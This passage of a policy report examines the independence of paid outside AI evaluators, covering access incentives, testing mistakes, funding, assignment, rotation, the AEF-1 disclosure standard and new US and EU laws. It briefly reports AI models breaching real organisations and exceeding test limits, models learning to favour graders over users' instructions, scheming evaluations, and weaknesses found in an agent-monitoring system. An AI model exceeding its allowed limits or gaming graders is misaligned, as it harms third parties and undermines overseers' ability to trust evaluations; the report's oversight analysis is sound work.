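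A developer can properly extend access after seeing that an evaluator is competent and can keep secrets. The access becomes a bribe only if the evaluator expects a favorable report to bring more of it than a critical one. The researchers' letter covers this case, since it rejects any reward that depends on the findings. But such a reward need not be written into a contract, because a developer can just take longer to grant access to an evaluator that annoyed it.

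So far, evaluators do not seem to have lost access because of critical findings. On 22 October, METR published the results of three weeks of testing in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research found new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. Less than four weeks later, OpenAI announced its new agreements with METR. Apollo and OpenAI had also reported unflattering results from earlier joint research, including that training can make models increasingly favour what they think a grader wants over users' instructions.

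The evidence is limited because both developers were under intense public pressure in the autumn of 2026 and would have looked bad if they had dropped a critic. METR also received a narrower scope than it had asked for, although nothing shows that OpenAI was punishing it.

Apollo Research's *Scheming research* records that in July Apollo found no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models it was compared with. By November Apollo had an agreement to work inside OpenAI. The agreement may have been a reward for good news, or OpenAI may have needed an evaluator who knew the subject and chosen one it had worked with for years. Telling which is true would require a record of evaluators who were refused more access after a harsh report, but such refusals rarely become public. Transluce's plan to publish its requests and OpenAI's answers would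 provide a little of that record.

### The tests run with Irregular

Outside testers made serious mistakes in 2026, but the mistakes on record do not look like cases of giving in to clients. According to an ITPro headline, misconfigurations by the security testing firm Irregular led to incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI had listed Irregular among its outside testers in 2025 under its earlier name, Pattern Labs.

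Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). On 4 August OpenAI (2026) described incidents in which its own models had exceeded the intended limits of outside tests. It attributed these incidents to how testers had set up and controlled the tests, combined with the models' growing abilities.

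It is unclear who paid Irregular for these tests. OpenAI said that two outside testing partners had identified the incidents in its case, and the developers themselves told the public. If OpenAI's account is right, the testers noticed their own failure and reported it to the client. An assessor going along with a false claim would have wanted to keep it quiet. But the breaches affected other organisations, which might have discovered them anyway, so nobody could have counted on keeping them secret.

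The incidents also involved a different kind of claim, because the testers were mistaken about the safety of the test itself and had not knowingly certified an unsafe model as safe. Their mistake would count as acquiescence only if someone knew or suspected that the test's boundaries would not hold and told the client, or let the client tell others, that they would. No public evidence suggests this.

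It is harder to tell whether the testers were careless or made an honest error, because that depends on whether a careful tester would have foreseen the problem. OpenAI's explanation is consistent with either, and OpenAI has an interest in how the public divides the blame. The gap between April and Anthropic's disclosure at the end of July also needs explaining. Either nobody noticed until July, which would mean the testers or the company monitored too loosely, or somebody noticed earlier and concealed it. The dates alone are not enough to tell which happened.

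When three rival developers use the same testing firm, one mistake by the firm can affect all three. Sharing a firm can also weaken a back-check, because a second developer's test will not reveal a flaw in the first if the firm set up both the same way. This problem would remain even if the developers had no influence over the firm.

### No documented case so far

As of December 2026, there is no documented case of a frontier AI evaluator knowingly approving a false claim. The controversies concern limited access, redactions, conflicts of interest and testing mistakes. Evaluators have published criticism of both leading developers, and several have described the limits of their own work more openly than financial auditors usually do.

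The absence of a known case of leniency is weak evidence that none has occurred. Embedded evaluation has existed for only a few months, and evaluators produce too few reports to reveal a pattern. The best evidence against Merrill Lynch and Andersen came from internal files, and nobody has published a comparable search of an AI evaluator's files.

A lawsuit might eventually reveal how OpenAI dealt with its outside evaluators. ITPro reports that California has sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI has not lost that case, and the allegations concern the company's conduct, not its evaluators'. But if the state obtains OpenAI's internal messages, they may show what the company told the evaluators, which of their requests it refused, and whether anyone asked them to soften a finding.

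## Safeguards proposed or enacted for paid AI evaluation

Legislators and researchers are writing rules for AI evaluators, though no one has yet caught an evaluator knowingly approving a false claim. They can draw on many older audit systems. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) compared audits in fields such as finance, health and transport. Nearly all the systems had a written standard, and all gave auditors some access to confidential information, which outside examiners of AI have struggled to get. The systems differed widely in who chose the auditor and who paid. Raji and colleagues concluded that requiring audits would achieve little without rules on auditor selection, pay, access, standards and publication.

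### Paying evaluators from a common fund

A developer cannot punish a strict evaluator by withholding its fee if the fee comes from a fund that all developers must pay into. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a fund for independent verification organizations (IVOs), which are private AI assessors licensed or recognised by a government. Companies would pay in advance, on a sliding scale. A separate administrator would pay the IVO as it completed agreed stages of the work, with no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more faults.

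American law already makes businesses pay for their own oversight. Public companies and broker-dealers fund the PCAOB, which oversees their auditors, and since 1992 drug makers have paid fees towards the government's review of their drugs. Voluntary funding is a weaker safeguard. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions to remove or keep posts. Meta can't take that money back, but the board depends on the company for any further funding.

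Koivula and Tlaie made a related argument in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* (Tech Policy Press, 2025). They object to assessors depending on developers for money, and they want trusted institutions in place before the first AI disaster. Their model is TÜV, the German inspection bodies that began with steam boilers. Boiler owners jointly paid for the early inspection associations, so an inspector could risk displeasing one owner, though perhaps not all of them together.

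The same weakness would be greater in AI, where a few developers would supply most of the money. A law could stop them from withholding it but not from lobbying for a smaller budget. Evaluators also need computing power, data and access to models, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) treats independence as a property of the whole arrangement, including who controls these resources. A funding law would therefore need to give evaluators a right of access to unreleased models.

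### Letting someone else choose the assessor

If a third party assigns the assessor, the client can't shop around for a lenient one. In 2010, after the financial crisis, the US Senate voted for Senator Al Franken's plan to have rating agencies assigned by a board under the SEC. The board, with investors in the majority, would have chosen the agency that gave each complex security its first rating. Issuers could have bought more ratings, but investors would have had at least one from an agency the issuer had not picked. The final Dodd-Frank Act required the SEC to study the idea, but the SEC never adopted it.

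So there are no results from that plan. The nearest evidence is the record of Egan-Jones, the agency that investors paid, whose coverage seems to have made S&P more responsive. Audits of plants in Gujarat also became more accurate after researchers assigned the auditors, though the auditors' fees and the checks on their work changed at the same time. In South Korea, many listed companies choose their own financial auditor for six years, and then the regulator appoints one for the next three, under a system that took effect in 2020.

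Kalkar and colleagues propose that IVOs bid for each AI evaluation by submitting a test plan. A committee with fixed terms and conflict-of-interest rules would reject technically inadequate plans before comparing prices. A developer could object to an IVO that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but could not choose the replacement. IVOs would then compete to please the committee rather than the developer, which is an improvement only if the committee cares about accuracy. The committee would also consider reviews of each IVO's earlier work, so a careless evaluator should eventually lose assignments.

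Some of the people who wrote the proposal belong to organisations that evaluate AI and could gain from a bigger market. Someone else should therefore estimate the plan's cost, though this conflict of interest is no reason to reject it. Assigning evaluators also requires enough candidates. If only two teams can test a model for biological risks and both have worked with its developer for years, it hardly matters who chooses between them.

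### Checking the evaluator's work

Somebody has to repeat some of an evaluator's work to catch careless tests, because neither a fund nor an impartial committee will catch them. Kalkar and colleagues propose setting aside a reserve for this, whose use neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block. A supervisor would review some evaluations at random, along with those that had serious consequences or drew credible complaints. Forensic laboratories already test their staff on cases with known answers. Kalkar and colleagues suggest including such cases in evaluators' ordinary work, so that evaluators do not know when someone is checking them.

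Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, with power to withdraw an evaluator's accreditation. The PCAOB's inspectors often can't tell from an auditor's files whether the accounts were wrong, so this body would need more access than they have, because it would have to test the model as well as review the evaluator's files.

Repeating a test also can't reveal problems that the test doesn't measure. Raji and colleagues give the example of the US government's regular tests of facial recognition software, which for years did not compare error rates between demographic groups. A second laboratory running the same tests would also have missed any difference. Outside researchers raised the issue in the Gender Shades audit. The government then measured the difference and found that the software was up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African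 American people than white men.

AI Evaluator Forum's September 2026 open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, asks developers to admit several evaluators with different expertise and let them say publicly where they disagree. This arrangement could reveal omissions as well as mistakes. But evaluators working on separate topics, as at OpenAI, do not check each other's work, so at least some of them would need to examine the same claim.

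### Other business, new jobs and one big client

After Enron, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act banned auditors from selling their audit clients services such as bookkeeping, valuations and the design of financial computer systems. Auditors may still sell these clients tax advice if the client's audit committee approves. The act also bars a firm from auditing a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that company's audit at the firm within the previous year.

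These rules address auditors' hopes of consulting fees or a well-paid job, both of which make a client worth more to them than its audit fee. How much the rules helped is unclear, because researchers never agreed on whether consulting fees had made auditors lenient. The rules are still sensible, because an auditor that designs a client's deals, as Andersen did for Enron, has to criticise its own work if it finds a fault in them.

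The EU also limits audit firms' financial dependence on their clients. For listed companies, banks and insurers, it caps the auditor's fees for permitted non-audit services at 70 per cent of the average audit fee over the past three years. If one such client provides more than 15 per cent of an audit firm's income for three years running, the firm must discuss the threat to its independence with the client's audit committee.

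AI evaluators could adopt the ban on other business now, as requested in the letter. Kalkar and colleagues also propose barring IVOs from selling repairs or advice to the companies they assess. The limit on each client's share of income would be much harder to copy. An evaluator needs at least seven clients to keep each below 15 per cent of its income, and there may not be seven frontier developers willing to give outsiders access.

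Rules on job changes between developers and evaluators should cover moves in both directions, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. An evaluator who used to work for the developer may have to judge a former colleague's work or their own, while one who hopes to work there next has a reason to please it. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, California's new law bars an auditor from assigning to an audit anyone who was materially responsible for its subject at the audited company within the past 12 months. The summary mentions no similar waiting period for auditors who want to join the client.

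### Changing the assessor every few years

The United States requires audit partners to rotate, whereas the EU requires companies to change the whole audit firm. Since 2016, listed companies, banks and insurers in the EU have generally had to do this after ten years, although countries can allow up to 20 if the company puts the work out to tender. A firm that must leave has less to lose by annoying the client in its last years on the audit, and it knows that a successor will soon look at its files.

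Mandatory rotation may help more by bringing in a new auditor than by reducing the income an auditor stands to lose. Dyck and colleagues found that much more misconduct came to light after Andersen's clients changed auditors, but an auditor who takes over on schedule may be less suspicious than one who fears inheriting another Enron. A ten-year limit was also too long to help with Wirecard, which EY had audited for about a decade when it collapsed. Germany afterwards abolished the option to extend an auditor's term beyond ten years. In the United States, the PCAOB considered mandatory audit firm rotation in 2011 but dropped the idea after strong opposition from companies and Congress.

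An AI rule would have to replace evaluators much more often, since Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between a leading developer's model releases at about two months. But *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends continuous embedded evaluation, partly because evaluators who know a company's systems can respond faster to an incident. Replacing them every year would lose that knowledge. A developer could instead keep one evaluator for several years and bring in a different one for each major release, with the right to read the first one's records.

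### Disclosure and the dispute over AEF-1

The AI Evaluator Forum published a standard for evaluators, AEF-1, in December 2025. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the forum. Under AEF-1, the developer must not control the evaluator's organisation or finances. The evaluator must publish a conflict-of-interest policy and disclose any conflicts that bear on a particular evaluation. The standard comes with a checklist that evaluators can publish with their reports.

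Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that 6 per cent of Transluce's 2025 revenue came from donations by OpenAI employees and 32 per cent from donations by Anthropic employees, all without conditions on its use. Transluce took no money from the companies themselves and had done no paid evaluations. The Anthropic share is more than twice the level at which an EU auditor must discuss its dependence on a client. Because the donations come from many individuals, one company cannot withdraw them as it could a fee, but the Anthropic donors may own shares whose value depends partly on what evaluators say about the company.

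*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) is the most detailed critique of the standard. AEF-1's checklist asks whether evaluation staff work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation. Someone who left last month, recently finished a consulting job or is waiting for a job offer can truthfully answer no. Scientific journals usually ask about a longer period, such as the previous 48 months at *PNAS*.

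Bak-Coleman found cases that fit this gap. One evaluator on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, but the answer to the question about simultaneous employment was no. A former OpenAI employee worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI, and the earlier job was missing from the report's AEF-1 checklist. Neither case shows that anyone softened a finding. Bak-Coleman's source for the first case is METR's own disclosures, which told readers more than the question required.

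The rule on control has a similar gap because it covers the developer under evaluation but not its rivals. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and OpenAI chose Goodfire as an embedded assessor in 2026. If Anthropic still owns the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar the work. Besides going easy on its client, an evaluator might be too harsh on an investor's competitor. Bak-Coleman doesn't claim that Anthropic controls Goodfire.

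Other objections concern relatives and friends, donors with undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and the hope of future access. That hope is the hardest to address, because every evaluator wants to be invited back and a checklist can only record this. Bak-Coleman also complains that the 19-page standard ignores decades of research on conflicts of interest in other fields.

After Bak-Coleman's first post, on evaluators' donors, people involved in the project pointed him to the existing standard, and he responded with this list of gaps. The forum had already said in its letter that far more work was needed beyond AEF-1, so its members may accept some of his points. Most of the gaps are easy to close by adding questions to the checklist about the past four years, job talks, competitors' stakes and donors' holdings.

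Even with better disclosure, readers would still have to judge how much to discount a report, which people do badly in experiments. Disclosure would be more useful to whoever assigns evaluators. For example, a committee that knows an evaluator has a job offer can choose someone else.

### Publishing without the client's approval

If clients can block publication, even a fair evaluator's published findings can look too favourable. Under the letter's proposals, developers could redact reports only for a limited time and only to protect things like trade secrets, privacy and security. Evaluators would also report directly to the company's board. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every quarter, with the evaluator keeping editorial control and stating whether any redaction affected the conclusions.

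Under Kalkar and colleagues' proposal, the company and the body that supervises IVOs would receive the full report, while the public would receive the result, what the evaluator tested and the limits of the test. "Insufficient evidence" would be a valid result, which removes an incentive to withhold files because a developer that did so could no longer count on a clean report. An arbitrator would settle disputes over access. EU law already takes a similar approach to researchers' requests for data from large online platforms. Researchers have to show that a request is necessary and proportionate, and the platform can propose an alternative.

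Requiring publication is not enough if nobody knows which reports should exist, as is the case under New York's hiring law. Kalkar and colleagues want each evaluator to record a plan before testing begins. If the supervisor also published a list of those plans, readers could see, for example, that a developer had commissioned three evaluations but released only one.

A client can misrepresent a published report, so an evaluator needs the right to correct the client's public claims about it as well as the right to publish it. Raji and colleagues describe how Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, claimed perfect accuracy under the "methodology" of the American Civil Liberties Union while it faced legal action over how it had collected people's faces.

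Evaluators now have to negotiate such rights in each contract. In September, NPR described them as working without uniform rules and with less power than the companies they assess. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms, partly to stop developers from offering the work to whichever evaluator accepts the tightest restrictions.

### What the new laws require

Several American states have passed laws on AI assessors, and the EU has a code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI. None of the four arrangements below clearly stops developers from choosing their own assessors.

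| Law or code | Is an assessment compulsory? | Who selects and pays | Who oversees the assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | A company that wants an audit commissions its own | The state's Government Operations Agency |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Yearly from 2028 for large frontier developers | The developer | Not specified |
| Federal FRONTIER AI Act (proposed) | Every six months for very large frontier developers | Unclear, but only licensed IVOs qualify | The Department of Commerce |
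| EU code of practice | For signatories' riskiest models, with exceptions | The developer | The code creates no licence; the EU's AI Office supervises developers |

California's governor signed two laws on AI auditing on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 requires anyone who sells audits of compliance with the state's AI laws to register by 2029. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or have interests likely to impair their objectivity, and they must keep their records for ten years. SB 813 adds a voluntary tier of independent verification organizations (IVOs), which must show expertise, independence and documented methods. Nine days later, the governor ordered officials to bring some deadlines forward by about a year and to consider placing IVOs inside frontier companies, according to Mondaq.

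CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* quotes AB 1405's author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, as saying that industry could not be expected to "grade its own homework". But under these laws a company can still hire its own auditor or decide not to have one.

Illinois is stricter about requiring audits. A large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check that it complies with the law's section on managing catastrophic risk. That section requires the developer to publish its own framework for handling such risks, so the developer probably writes much of what the auditor checks. The auditor must be competent and financially independent of frontier companies. Since the developer hires the auditor, this presumably bars the auditor from owning shares in these companies or doing other business with them, but not from accepting the audit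 fee.

The bipartisan FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would add a federal licence. Kalkar and colleagues' survey of American laws and bills mentions no common fund or assignment of assessors in this bill or any other. Connecticut comes closest, with a pilot in which the state approves up to five IVOs, but companies take part voluntarily.

Signatories of the EU code promise to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test models that pose systemic risk. The code exempts a model similar to one already shown to be safe and a developer that searches properly but finds nobody qualified. What counts as qualified or independent is still under discussion, and the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop on the subject.

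The EU's more promising safeguard is in the AI Act itself, which lets the Commission evaluate a model or appoint experts to do so. According to Future of Life Institute (2026), draft rules would give the Commission access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), the computers it runs on and anything the developer's employees can see. The Commission could therefore order a back-check that the developer neither arranged nor paid for. The safeguard's value will depend on how often the Commission uses this power and whether it can find the experts.

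### Whether licensed evaluators would compete on leniency

A licence shows that an IVO met a minimum standard when it applied, but developers could still favour the most lenient licensed IVOs, as car owners in New York do with licensed garages. Kalkar and colleagues cite credit ratings before 2008, when banks could shop around among officially recognised agencies.

The state could revoke an IVO's licence, as Ohio's bill would allow if the IVO lost its independence or its methods became obsolete. The earlier model gives a rough idea of how many evaluations the state would have to recheck for this threat to deter false passes. Suppose an IVO has five equally valuable clients and would lose all of them if it lost its licence. It gains by going along with one client's false claim unless the chance of exposure is above 20 per cent. If a back-check detects a false pass 60 per cent of the time,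 the state would have to recheck more than a third of evaluations. If the IVO had only two clients, the state would have to recheck more than five in six.

Kalkar and colleagues' proposal is stronger because it removes the reward for leniency. If a committee assigns the IVO and a fund pays it, the developer can't take its business elsewhere, so a fairly small risk of losing the licence should be enough to deter the IVO from being lenient. The IVO might still hope for a job or a donation from the developer, so the other limits would remain necessary. No legislature has adopted this combination for AI.

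Some of the new laws may make lenient auditors more valuable to companies. In California an audit can help a company reduce its legal liability for harm, and in Connecticut a verified company can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. These benefits give companies a reason to volunteer for evaluation, but they also make a false pass more valuable to a company that knows its product is dangerous. The benefits would be harder to abuse if a company lost them whenever a back-check contradicted the report.

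A federal discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would protect IVOs from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct, so they would not be liable for carelessness. Evaluators who knowingly approved a false claim could still lose in court, but only if someone proved they knew it was false, which investigators rarely managed even in the accounting scandals.

There is good reason to give evaluators some protection from lawsuits, since a developer could ruin a small nonprofit just by suing it. The letter asks for safeguards against retaliatory suits, and Brundage and colleagues would protect good-faith auditors who follow established practice. A law could block developers from suing over honest findings while still letting people harmed by a careless report sue. But most evaluators could not pay large damages, so the law might have to require insurance.

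Insurers could also help choose the evaluator. An insurer that has to pay when a model causes harm would lose money by relying on a false pass, so it has more reason than the developer to hire a strict evaluator. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require frontier companies that sell to the state to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. Insurers would still struggle to price rare catastrophes, and they might exclude the worst harms from their policies.

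### The costs of strict independence

Each of these rules shrinks an already small pool of evaluators, which Kalkar and colleagues describe as overlapping heavily with the staff of frontier companies and their contractors. A four-year ban on people who had worked for any developer would exclude many of those who know how developers train and monitor their models. The remaining evaluators might be less likely to find problems, even if they were more willing to report them.

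A long ban therefore makes more sense for the person who leads an evaluation and signs the report than for everyone on the team. The rest of the team could follow a rule like the American Heart Association's, which lets an expert with ties to a competing product join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations affected. A former employee could then share their knowledge of a system without deciding whether it passed.

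Evaluators and developers can be tied by more than money and job histories. Kalkar and colleagues cite researchers at the Center for Democracy & Technology who warn of a "monoculture" in which the two groups share friends, training and ideas about which risks matter. A cooling-off period would not change this. Training people from other fields as evaluators would, but it would take time, and somebody would have to pay for it before the trainees could do useful work.

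Developers also have secrets to protect. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting evaluators, supervising their work, limiting what they take off the premises and keeping them away from unrelated projects. Each measure reduces the risk of leaks, but supervision may discourage staff from speaking frankly, and an evaluator who sees only the agreed project is less likely to find unexpected problems.

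If someone other than the client pays an evaluator, that funder gains influence too. Donors have views about AI and sometimes own shares in AI companies. Governments buy AI systems, may want their own country's developers to win, and can replace the people in charge of oversight, as the SEC did at the PCAOB. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that a body outside government could supervise IVOs, to protect it from political changes and public-sector salary limits. They would also have lawmakers decide which risks need evaluation, so that evaluators could not impose their own priorities. A donor-funded evaluator and a government one could both be biased, but probably for different reasons, so having both test the same model would make either bias easier to notice.
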